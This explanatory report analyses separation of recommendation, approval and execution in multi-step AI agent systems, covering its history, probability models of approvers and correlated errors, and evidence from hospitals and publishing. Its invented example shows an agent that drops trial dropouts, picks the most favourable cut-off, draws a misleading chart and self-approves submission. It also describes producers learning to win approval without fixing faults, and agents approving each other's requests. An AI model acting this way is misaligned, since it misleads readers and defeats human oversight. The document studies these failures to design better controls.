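# Separating recommendation, approval and execution in multi-step AI systems

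## What is separated, and where the idea comes from

Separation of duties is the rule that no one party may complete a sensitive task alone. Businesses have long followed it (the person who orders goods does not also approve the payment), and computer security adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s. The same issue now arises with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, open files and call other services. One agent can plan a piece of work, carry it out, judge the result and release it. Under separation of duties, different parties recommend, approve and execute an action, so that no single model response decides a *consequential output*. This is a result or action that is hard or impossible to undo once released, such as a submitted paper, a payment or a deletion.

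A *turn* is one response a model generates in a conversation. The *context* is all the text the model can see when it generates a turn, which in an ordinary conversation includes its earlier turns.

### One analysis in one conversation

In an invented example, a hospital team has run a trial on 240 people with high blood pressure, 120 on drug A and 120 on drug B. The team gives the data to one agent and asks it to determine which drug works better and write a paper. The agent does everything in a single conversation and makes five choices along the way.

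Of the 120 patients on each drug, 30 on drug A and 10 on drug B stopped treatment early. In designing the analysis, the agent leaves them out and compares only the 90 and 110 who finished. If patients stopped taking drug A because it didn't help them, leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is, even though the exclusion seems like routine data cleaning.

The agent then chooses the parameters. It needs a cut-off for who counts as a responder, so it tries falls of 5, 10 and 15 mmHg and keeps 10, which gives the widest gap between the drugs. With that cut-off, 63 of 90 patients respond to drug A (70%) and 60 of 110 to drug B (55%), with a p-value of about 0.03. Trying three cut-offs and keeping the best one raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5%. For three independent tests the chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, but these three overlap, so it is somewhat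 lower. The agent has also tuned the cut-off on a set of patients that the design had already skewed.

To interpret the results, the agent compares 70% with 55% and writes that drug A is more effective. If it had counted everyone who stopped early as a non-responder, it would have found 63 of 120 (52.5%) against 60 of 120 (50%), a difference that is not statistically significant (p-value about 0.70). But the agent is interpreting the results table, which leaves out the forty missing patients.

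The agent makes this worse by drawing a bar chart whose axis starts at 50%, so drug A's bar is more than four times as tall as drug B's.

Finally, the agent rereads the paper. The text matches the table and the chart, so the agent recommends submission. If it also has the login for the journal's website, it submits the paper.

The final step had very little chance of catching the first mistake. Each step started from the output of the previous one, and the closing check only compared parts of the paper that all lacked the same forty patients, so their agreement is no evidence that the finding is right. Self-attribution bias (a model's tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own) could make this worse, but the chain fails even with an impartial agent.

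### The same analysis with the steps divided

A designer can divide the work among four roles. A *producer* proposes an output or action. A *reviewer* reports faults but cannot by itself stop the output. An *approver* must consent before anyone can release the output. An *executor* carries out an approved action and cannot carry out any other. A person, a model or an ordinary program can fill any of these roles.

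A model is an approver only if it can stop the action from going ahead. One that writes "the dropouts worry me" in a log while the paper goes out anyway is a reviewer, even if its designer calls it an approver.

The redesign also uses two tools. A *fixed rule check* is a test in ordinary code that uses no model judgement and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A *pre-specified analysis plan* records the question, data, tests and pass criteria, and is locked before anyone sees a result.

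| Choice | Who proposes | Who approves | Who executes | What the proposer may see | What the proposer cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis design | Planning model | Statistician, plus a fixed rule check that the plan assigns a result to every patient who entered the trial | A program that files the plan as read-only | The trial question and column names, no outcomes | The plan, once filed |
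| Parameters | Planning model, in the same plan | Statistician, plus a fixed rule check that each cut-off has exactly one value | The analysis program, which reads the cut-offs from the plan | The trial question and column names, no outcomes | The data, and the cut-offs once filed |
| Interpretation | Writing model, in a new conversation | Statistician | A program that places the approved text in the manuscript | The plan and the full results, including who stopped treatment | The results and the pass criteria |
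| Figures | Writing model, as a written specification | Fixed rule check that the plotted numbers match the results and that bars start at zero | The plotting program | The plan and the full results | The numbers behind the chart |
| Submission | Writing model | Lead investigator, after a second model has reviewed the plan, data and manuscript | A program that holds the journal login and accepts only the approved file | The finished manuscript | The file after approval, and the login |

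The arrangement in the table guards against the original mistake. The statistician receives the proposal to analyse only those who finished before anyone knows which drug it favours, and so can judge the method without being swayed by an attractive result. If the statistician misses the problem, the rule check stops the plan because patients who leave early have no assigned result. The planning model can't search for a good cut-off because it never sees the outcomes.

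The arrangement in the table can still let a bad plan through. If the statistician approves a bad plan and nobody wrote the rule about missing patients, the analysis program will carry out that plan, and the separate parties lower down will mostly be checking that it did. The statistician's approval would be a *false acceptance*, the approval of an output that is wrong or harmful. Extra checks can also cause a *false rejection*, the refusal of an output that is right or harmless, and they take up the statistician's time.

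*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a similar division for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on each one, an executor runs only those the gate has approved, and an auditor checks the log on a schedule. In this report's terms, the auditor is a reviewer because it reports unresolved items after the fact. Jing also ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets the executor use it only once. The last row of the table borrows the idea of tying approval to exact content, because an approval that names only "the manuscript" would also cover later edits.

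### Five things that can be separated

Two parties can differ in context, information, model, authority to act, and method of checking. A design can separate any one of these and leave others shared, so readers learn little from being told only that a system "uses a separate reviewer".

Separating context usually takes the least effort. The checker starts a new conversation without the producer's turns. In the table, the writing model never reads the planning model's reasons, so it has no earlier position to stay consistent with.

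A party's information is the set of facts it can get at. If someone opens the new conversation with the producer's own summary of the results, the new context adds no new information, and the forty patients are still missing. The second model in the last row therefore gets the data as well as the manuscript. Withholding information can also help, as when the planning model works without outcomes. Two models with different information always have different contexts, because the context is everything a model can see, but different contexts can contain the same information.

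Using different models separates the roles further. Two conversations with the same model share whatever that model learned wrongly. This is one source of *correlated errors*, mistakes that two parties make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a demanding standard of independence for ordinary software. It counts two content filters as independent when they use different code bases and supporting libraries, for instance two image filters built on different vendors' JPEG libraries. By analogy, one language model called twice with different instructions would not qualify.

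Authority concerns what a party can actually bring about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank that owes a client compensation. In one version of the bank, the case handler has no access to payments, and the client gets nothing. In another, the case handler can pay directly. In a third, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer (an approver, in this report's terms) can only approve one, so the money moves only if both act. The second and third banks can both compensate the client, but the second needs one party to do it and the third needs two.

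A check can use fixed rules or a model's judgement. A rule gives the same result however well someone argues, but it covers only what its writer thought of. A model can flag an odd reason for excluding patients even if no rule mentions it, but it can also accept a bad reason that is well written. The table uses rules where the criterion is exact, such as whether the plotted numbers match, and model judgement where it is not.

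Authority is the easiest of the five to fake. Suppose a designer gives the journal login to two agents, an "Analyst" and an "Approver". Either can submit a paper alone, so adding the second agent only creates another way for a bad paper to be submitted. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*, which increases the number of agents but not the number that must agree. Agents with different names but the same permissions are not separated. A practical test is to remove the Approver and check whether the paper can still be submitted. This test follows from how Chen and colleagues measure joint authority, which is by looking for the smallest groups that can bring about an outcome.

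Splitting the permissions is not enough if the agents can approve one another's requests. Jing, drawing on an industry analysis, points out that a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can in effect approve their own by routing them through each other. If the Analyst can start the Approver and write its instructions, the Approver's decision may be little more than the Analyst's own.

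### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than computing. In the Three Departments of imperial China, one office drafted, another reviewed and a third executed. Jing names the four-role design after them, but uses them only as organisational inspiration.

The usual starting point in computer security is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them is separation of privilege: where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one. They credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this mattered for computers. Once the lock is closed, different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit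 box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command.

The word "accident" extends the argument beyond dishonesty to mistakes like the one in the drug trial. Other principles on the list support this argument. Complete mediation means checking every access for authority, and being suspicious of any shortcut that relies on a remembered result of an earlier check. Least privilege means giving each program and user only what the job requires. The holder of a key is a "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the entity to which a system grants authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability". An agent that shares its authorisations with the agent it is supposed to check is not a principal in any useful sense, even if it has its own name. Saltzer and Schroeder say the principles serve best as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks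 one needs a careful second look but may still be acceptable.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought the bookkeeping version of this idea to computer security in a 1987 paper that compared commercial and military policy. Military policy mainly restricted who could read secrets, while businesses were more concerned with fraud and error in their records. Clark and Wilson identified two old defences against both. The well-formed transaction lets people change data only through procedures that keep the books internally consistent. Separation of duty is meant to keep the books consistent with the outside world. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. If one employee did all four, the company could pay for goods that never came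 and the books would still balance. The single agent's paper has the same defect, because its text, table and chart are consistent with each other but don't match what happened to the patients.

In October 1987, soon after the paper appeared, computer scientists, auditors and government security bodies met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to work towards a model of information integrity. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the meeting as a response to Clark and Wilson. Related work on separation made the rule more flexible by applying it to each case instead of fixing each person's role. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques on others, but may not issue a cheque on a voucher he prepared. An AI system could rotate its roles in the same way.

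The rule now has a standard form as control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue, which requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define system access to support that separation. NIST adds that those who administer access control should not also administer the audit. It describes the aim as limiting the abuse of authorised privileges and reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which implies that two people acting together can defeat the control. NIST does not list AC-5 among the changes in its August 2025 release of the catalogue. It is also developing versions of its controls for AI agents, with separate use cases for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

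These texts can focus on separating authority because people are already separate in most of the other ways that matter. A second clerk has a separate memory, separate training and a separate job to lose, whereas a second AI agent may have none of these unless a designer supplies them. Dividing roles among agents as a bank divides them among staff therefore reproduces only part of what makes the bank's rule work.

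### When a recommendation is already the decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describes these terms as its own working vocabulary. The distinction between recommendation and decision holds only while the person who receives the recommendation exercises some judgement, so even a real division of authority can have no effect in practice.

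The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer whose credit application failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for the logic behind it and for erasure of the data. Formally, the agency only supplied the score and the bank decided. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated individual decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the ruling depended on the German court's report that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also said that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would leave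 a gap in legal protection, in a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. The ruling interprets one article of data protection law and does not set a general test for AI systems, but its reasoning carries over to them. If the lead investigator submits whatever the writing model recommends, the model has made the decision. A high approval rate does not prove this on its own, since a careful approver who receives only good papers will also approve nearly all of them, so the test is whether the approver would reject a bad paper.

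EU law also contains an explicit two-person rule for one use of AI. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The rule does not cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It does not apply yet, because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved its start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

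## How much a second check can remove in theory

Basic probability shows how much an approver can help with an output like the drug-trial paper. Let p be the probability that the producer's output is wrong, m the share of wrong outputs the approver accepts (its false acceptance rate), and f the share of correct outputs it rejects (its false rejection rate).

### One producer and one approver

A wrong output gets through with probability pm, and a right one gets through with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Nothing else leaves the system, so the share of released outputs that are wrong is

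pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 10% of outputs are wrong (p = 0.10), the approver might accept 20% of the wrong ones (m = 0.20) and refuse 10% of the right ones (f = 0.10). Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are then wrong and the approver accepts 20 of them. The other 900 are right and it accepts 810. Of the 830 released outputs, 20 (about 2.4%) are wrong, compared with 10% without an approver. The approver also refuses 90 right outputs, or 9% of everything produced. More than half of its 170 refusals are mistakes, so the people whose work it refuses can see it as a nuisance even when it is useful.

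The same formula is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that a released output is wrong are p/(1 − p) multiplied by m/(1 − f). The approver affects only the second factor, so it lowers these odds only if it accepts wrong outputs less often than right ones. An approver that accepts everything leaves the odds unchanged, and so does one that refuses seven outputs in ten at random.

A second check removes fewer errors when a model checks its own work. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the model had produced that answer itself. In the example, m = 0.20 means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 0.58, or m of about 0.37, and the share of released outputs that are wrong rises to about 4.3%. Multiplying by 8.53 gives m of about 0.68 and a share of about 7.8%.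 In that case the approver reduces the share of wrong outputs by less than a quarter, and it still refuses 90 correct outputs for every 1,000 it checks.

These figures are illustrative and should not be read as a forecast. The odds ratios come from one task (questions about medical images) and six small models. They are also adjusted for the question, so applying them to an average rate somewhat overstates the effect. A model that favours its own work may also refuse fewer of its own right answers, which would lower f, but even an f of zero would only reduce the 7.8% to 7.0%.

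### Adding more approvers

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, used this kind of model to compare ways of organising a company or an economy. In their "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two people approve it. In their "polyarchy", either person can approve it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. They also consider committees, which approve a project if it gets a minimum number of votes.

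Authority replication, where the "Analyst" and the "Approver" both hold the journal login, produces a polyarchy. The table applies the example's numbers to each arrangement, assuming that approvers make mistakes independently.

| Who must approve | Released outputs that are wrong | Right outputs refused, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 0% |
| Either of two approvers | 3.9% | 0.9% |
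| One approver | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Two of three approvers | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Both of two approvers | 0.5% | 17.1% |

Adding a second approver makes the released work worse than with one approver if either can release an output alone. Requiring both to approve leaves far fewer errors in the released work but discards about a sixth of all outputs. Requiring a majority of three leaves fewer errors and discards less than a single approver does, but each output needs three reviews.

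Whether another required approver is worth having depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Sah and Stiglitz assign a return to good projects and a loss to bad ones. They find that both approvals should be required if projects on which two reviewers disagree lose money on average, but that the second review is pointless if those projects make money. With the example's numbers, the first approver is worth requiring if the loss from releasing a wrong output is more than about 1.1 times the value of a right output. A second is worth requiring only if the ratio is above about 5, and a third only above about 23. These thresholds ignore the cost of the reviews. So it can make sense to require two approvals for a payment or a deletion and only one for a draft.

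Sah and Stiglitz also show that combining hierarchies and polyarchies in enough layers can produce perfect screening, however fallible each reviewer is, as long as reviewers do better than chance. In their account, only cost prevents this. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) therefore treats the best number of reviewers as a balance between the two kinds of error and the cost of evaluation. The perfect-screening result also requires reviewers' mistakes to be independent, which is the assumption AI systems are most likely to break.

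### When the parties make the same mistakes

The producer and the approver may have the same blind spots. This doesn't make the formula wrong, because m already refers to the errors this particular producer makes. It does mean that a designer can easily measure the wrong m. Suppose the designer tests the approver on a random collection of faults and finds that it misses 20%. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a theoretical preprint, writes the chance that the producer errs and the approver misses it as

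pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here q is the approver's overall miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two events. If p = 0.10, q = 0.20 and ρ = 0, then 2% of outputs are wrong and are approved. If ρ = 0.3, that share rises to 5.6%. The approver then misses 56% of this producer's faults, compared with 20% of the test faults, and 6.5% of released outputs are wrong instead of 2.4%.

Approvers who have never been in contact can also miss the same things. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this happens with programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In their model, an input's difficulty is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If some inputs are more difficult than others, two programs chosen at random will fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, and the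 excess is exactly the variance of difficulty across inputs. Failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in practice.

The same reasoning applies to approvers. Suppose 80% of wrong outputs have an easy fault that each approver accepts 5% of the time, and 20% have a hard fault that each approver accepts 80% of the time. Each approver accepts 20% of wrong outputs overall, as before. If their errors were independent, two approvers would both accept 4% of wrong outputs. Instead, they both accept 13%, because most of the wrong outputs that one approver accepts have the hard fault, which the other usually accepts too.

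Majority voting helps even less here. Three voters would accept about 10% of wrong outputs if they were independent, but in this example they accept 18.5%, which is hardly better than one approver. Nine voters accept 19.6%. Adding voters makes the result worse because most voters miss a hard fault, and a larger panel is more likely to have a majority that misses it. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether redundant software might have a best number of versions for this sort of reason.

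A different kind of check can do more than another approver of the same kind. Suppose a fixed rule catches half of the hard faults and none of the easy ones, and never refuses a right output. With one approver plus this rule, 12% of wrong outputs get through, compared with 13% for two approvers. False rejections also stay at 9% of all outputs, instead of rising to 17.1% with a second approver. In the drug trial, a program that counts patients could easily detect the forty missing patients, who are very hard to detect from the manuscript alone.

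### Counting correlated checks

The *effective sample size* is a common summary of how much independent evidence a group of correlated checks provides. If k checks have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, then averaging their errors reduces the variance less than it would with independent checks. The average is as steady as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent checks. Eight checks with a correlation of 0.53 therefore count as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7. Adding more of them hardly helps, since the count can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.9 here.

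The 0.53 comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), which measured how the errors of one automatic checker, rather than several, cluster across eight answers to the same mathematics question. Some of that clustering may only reflect that certain questions are harder. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) looked at several models judging the same item and found that nine judges counted as about 2.2.

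It is tempting to treat the eight checks as 1.7 independent approvers and put that into the released-error formula. This doesn't work. Consider eight approvers who must all agree, each of whom accepts 20% of wrong outputs, with a correlation of 0.53 between every pair. There are very different ways for this to happen:

- On 53% of wrong outputs the eight approvers behave as one, giving a single shared verdict, and on the rest they decide independently. All eight then accept about 10.6% of wrong outputs.
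- About 68% of wrong outputs have an obvious fault that everyone catches. On the other 32%, each approver has a 62% chance of accepting and decides independently. All eight then accept only about 0.7%.

The effective sample size is 1.7 in both cases, but the number of wrong outputs released differs by a factor of about fourteen. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that effective size does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On one of their benchmarks, the panel with the smallest effective size had the most accurate vote because its members were individually much better. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula gives the correct variance ratio for raw error rates only if all the judges' errors are equally variable. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture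 shared failures, because the chance of failing together depends on the input.

The effective sample size is best used to judge how much weight a unanimous verdict deserves. If eight approvers have an effective sample size of 1.7, their agreement is much weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be. Estimating how many wrong outputs they will release requires a separate count of how often all eight accept the same wrong output.

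### Why the analysis has to come before the results

A statistical test is a kind of approver. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level still finds one 5% of the time, so its m is 0.05. Its f is the chance that it misses a real effect. If half of the treatments a team studies do nothing and the test detects 80% of real effects, by the same formula about 6% of the team's positive findings are wrong.

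Suppose the agent now runs 20 independent tests on each treatment and reports whichever one succeeds. If the treatment does nothing, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. The agent has raised the approver's m from 0.05 to 0.64 without changing the test. If a real effect nearly always shows up in at least one of the 20 tests, about 39% of the team's positive findings are now wrong.

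The overall chance of a false positive is lower when the tests overlap, as the three cut-offs in the drug trial did, but an approver who sees only the finished paper can't tell how much lower. Recalculating the one reported test will give the same p-value, and the paper will look sound. If the approver knew there had been 20 tests, it could require each to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which would bring the overall chance back to just under 5%. To do that, the approver needs an honest record of every test, including the ones that found nothing.

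Locking a plan before anyone sees the results avoids the problem more directly. The plan specifies a single test, so there is only one chance to get a false positive and m stays at 0.05. The plan has to come first because an agent that has seen the results can try many tests and then write a plan containing only the one that came out positive.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p, m and f as fixed. In a working system, adding the check can change all of them.

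The producer may become less careful because a check follows. The person running the system might switch to a cheaper model, or stop reading drafts before they go to the approver. Sah and Stiglitz make a similar point, that the mix of projects people propose depends on their incentives, and so partly on how likely the organisation is to accept each kind. With m = 0.20 and f = 0.10, the producer's error rate would have to rise from 10% to 33% to cancel the benefit of the check. With a weaker check (m = 0.68), a rise to about 13% would be enough.

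Feedback can teach the producer to satisfy the approver without fixing the fault. If the approver objects that a paper doesn't justify excluding some patients, the producer might win approval either by restoring the patients or by writing a more convincing justification. Even if the producer learns nothing, repeated attempts give a wrong output more chances to be accepted. If the approver's verdicts on each attempt were independent, a wrong output with a 20% chance of acceptance would have a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts. An approver that consistently objects to the same fault would do better. But when Jin and colleagues fed a model's verdicts back to it over five turns, most of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had been accepted.

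Extra levels also take time, which Sah and Stiglitz leave out, along with the costs and errors of communication. A right output that arrives too late to use is much like a false rejection. If 5% of the right outputs that the approver accepts arrive too late, the effective f rises from 0.10 to 0.145.

Each handover between parties can also introduce a fault, such as an old file, a dropped condition or a misread unit. A fault introduced before approval raises p, though the approver may still catch it, but no one checks for faults introduced afterwards. If 1% of approved correct outputs become wrong on the way to the executor, the share of executed outputs that are wrong rises from 2.4% to 3.4%, which undoes a noticeable part of what the approver achieved. Tying approval to the exact bytes that will run, as Jing does, protects against changes after approval.

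### What an experiment has to measure

A test of the principle needs more than the approver's accuracy. An approver that accepts everything is 90% accurate when the producer is right 90% of the time, and it removes no errors at all. These are the quantities that matter:

- The producer's error rate p, on the same tasks, both when it works alone and when it knows that a check follows.
- The false acceptance rate m, on errors the producer really made. An approver's success with planted faults may not carry over.
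- The false rejection rate f, on the producer's right outputs.
- Every approver's verdict on every output, so that the experimenter can count how often they all accept the same wrong one instead of inferring it from an average correlation.
- How m and f change when the producer revises and resubmits after a refusal.
- The share of executed outputs that are wrong, which includes faults from handovers after approval.
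- The number of analyses the producer tried, whether or not it reported them.
- The time, computation and human attention that each arrangement uses.

The experimenter also needs to decide which outputs are right without relying on the producer or the approver, for example by using problems with known answers. If the approver's own model supplies the answers, the experiment will count shared mistakes as successes.

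To find out which kind of separation helps, an experimenter can give the same stored outputs to approvers that differ in only one respect. For example, one approver could see the producer's conversation while an otherwise identical one does not. To test the whole arrangement, the experimenter should compare it with a single agent that gets the same total computation, because extra computation might improve the work without any division of roles.

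Such experiments also need more outputs than one might expect, because only wrong outputs provide information about m, and a good producer makes few of them. If the producer is wrong 10% of the time, 200 outputs contain about 20 wrong ones. An approver that accepts 4 of those 20 has a measured m of 0.20, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. With f = 0.10 and p = 0.10, that range means that anywhere from under 1% to about 5% of released outputs are wrong.

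## Evidence from hospitals, scientific publishing and multi-version software

Researchers have measured the results of separating checking from doing in a few fields that have long done so. In hospitals, a second nurse checks a medicine before the patient gets it, and the evidence mainly concerns withholding information from the checker. Some scientific journals approve a study's design before anyone has results, and the evidence there concerns when approval happens. Engineers of safety-critical systems have had several people write separate versions of the same program and combined the outputs by vote, which provides evidence about using different authors.

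### A second nurse

A second nurse can check a dose independently or after hearing the first nurse's answer. In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The correct dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml of a syrup with 120 mg in every 5 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and draws up 13.1 ml. In an *independent* check, the second nurse reads the chart and works out the dose herself before looking at the syringe, so she expects 7.5 ml and sees the mistake. In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells her the dose is 13.1 ml, and she agrees when she sees that amount in the syringe. The primed check only shows that the syringe matches the first nurse's answer, and it makes confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see, more likely.

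*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of double checking in hospitals and rated three as good. One of these, an observational study of 1,058 doses in Finland, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Another was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses faced planted errors. Of the pairs who had to double-check, 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who didn't. With so few pairs, this difference could have been chance, and the two groups were also giving different drugs. The third good study measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy.

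Some of the weaker studies show how easy it is to miscount errors. In a trial of 5,238 insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers found the other group's errors by reading patient records. People under-report their mistakes, so double checking would have looked better even if it did nothing. The apparent benefit was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

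Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether or how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the review doesn't show that independent checks fail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks in its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*.

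*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) then provided much better data on what nurses do. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, recording each of the 5,140 doses they gave to 1,523 patients and how they checked it. A reviewer compared the recorded doses with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses had been double-checked. Hospital policy required a double check for some medicines and left it to the nurse for others.

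| Hospital policy | Doses with a double check | Share with an error | Doses without one | Share with an error | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 3,332 | 40.5% | 231 | 42.4% | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) |
| Double check optional | 416 | 26.2% | 1,161 | 33.7% | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer errors with a double check. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference where policy required the check, although the confidence interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The error rates look so high partly because many of these errors were minor.

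The policy called for independent checks and included a flow chart of the steps. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent check, nurses did one on 36 (1%) and did a primed check on 92.5%. The study therefore provides much evidence about primed checks but almost none about independent ones. It also shows that a written instruction to check independently may have very little effect when the two parties are standing together and can talk. The hospital's records might not reveal this. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, likewise warns that a documented check may not have been independent.

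Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, but only seven of the 416 were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. A nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure may get more careful attention than one who asks because the rules require it. Nurses who were handling other tasks at the same time also asked for fewer checks, so perhaps those with time to ask also had time to prepare the dose carefully. These explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

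*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article, describes a recent simulation by Westbrook's group in which nurses checked medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs who checked independently of each other. The trial had 82 nurses and 640 opportunities to catch an error. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. The benefit was limited to nurses with at least five years' experience.

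If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors independently, a pair would miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. Some errors are probably hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Westbrook emphasises social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task, and reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together caught more than a nurse alone. She also reports that nurses overwhelmingly thought independent checks were not feasible on busy wards.

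Checks that miss errors still take time. In the Sydney hospital, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which Westbrook and colleagues estimated cost A$2.7 million a year. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) reports on a unit that stopped requiring these checks. Over 40 months and 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines, the rate of reported errors did not change significantly. Staff reports miss many errors, so this is weaker evidence than direct observation. But some checks clearly do very little. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses came to double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake.

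Withholding the first nurse's answer has the best support of any feature, though that support is modest. The simulation with 43 pairs compared the two kinds of check directly. Independent checks caught both planted errors more often, but the numbers were small. The larger trial compared independent checks only with checks by a single nurse.

Withholding an answer is easier with language models than with nurses, because it only takes a new conversation that leaves the answer out. However, the simulation suggests that the second nurse's own experience mattered, and a second copy of a model has the same training and weights (the learned numbers that determine its responses) as the first. How much the nurses improved therefore can't be used to predict how much a second copy would add.

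### Approval before there are results

In ordinary scientific publishing, editors and reviewers see a study's results before deciding whether to publish it. They can favour papers whose results support the hypothesis, which gives researchers a reason to keep analysing the data until it seems to do so. For a *Registered Report*, researchers submit their question and planned methods, reviewers assess them, and the journal makes this decision before the results are known.

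Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the two formats in psychology, using the 71 Registered Reports published by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. This gap of 52 percentage points is far larger than the sampling error of about 12 points either way.

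Scheel and colleagues suggest that the Registered Reports plausibly had less publication bias, less inflated false-positive rates, or both. But authors choose their format, and may choose this one for riskier hypotheses. Researchers who expect a negative result gain the most from a journal's promise to publish whatever the result, and the same applies to those running replications of earlier studies. *Registered Reports*, an early article on the format, argues that scientists otherwise have few incentives to run replications or report negative results.

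Under plausible assumptions, this rival explanation could account for only part of the gap. Suppose each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. If half of the hypotheses are true, 42.5% of the results will be positive, which is close to the rate in the Registered Reports. If every hypothesis is true, 80% will be positive. Riskier hypotheses could therefore explain a fall from 80% to 44%. But for ordinary papers to reach 96% without selection, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to detect the effect. It is much more likely that authors and journals selected results, whether by leaving studies unpublished, trying several analyses, or writing the hypothesis after seeing the data.

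A closer comparison would pair each Registered Report with a similar ordinary paper. O’Mahony (2023) set out to build a database of such pairs in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. Even close matching can't fully remove the problem, because two papers on the same topic can test hypotheses that their authors thought had very different chances of being correct. Randomly assigning studies to a format would be more convincing.

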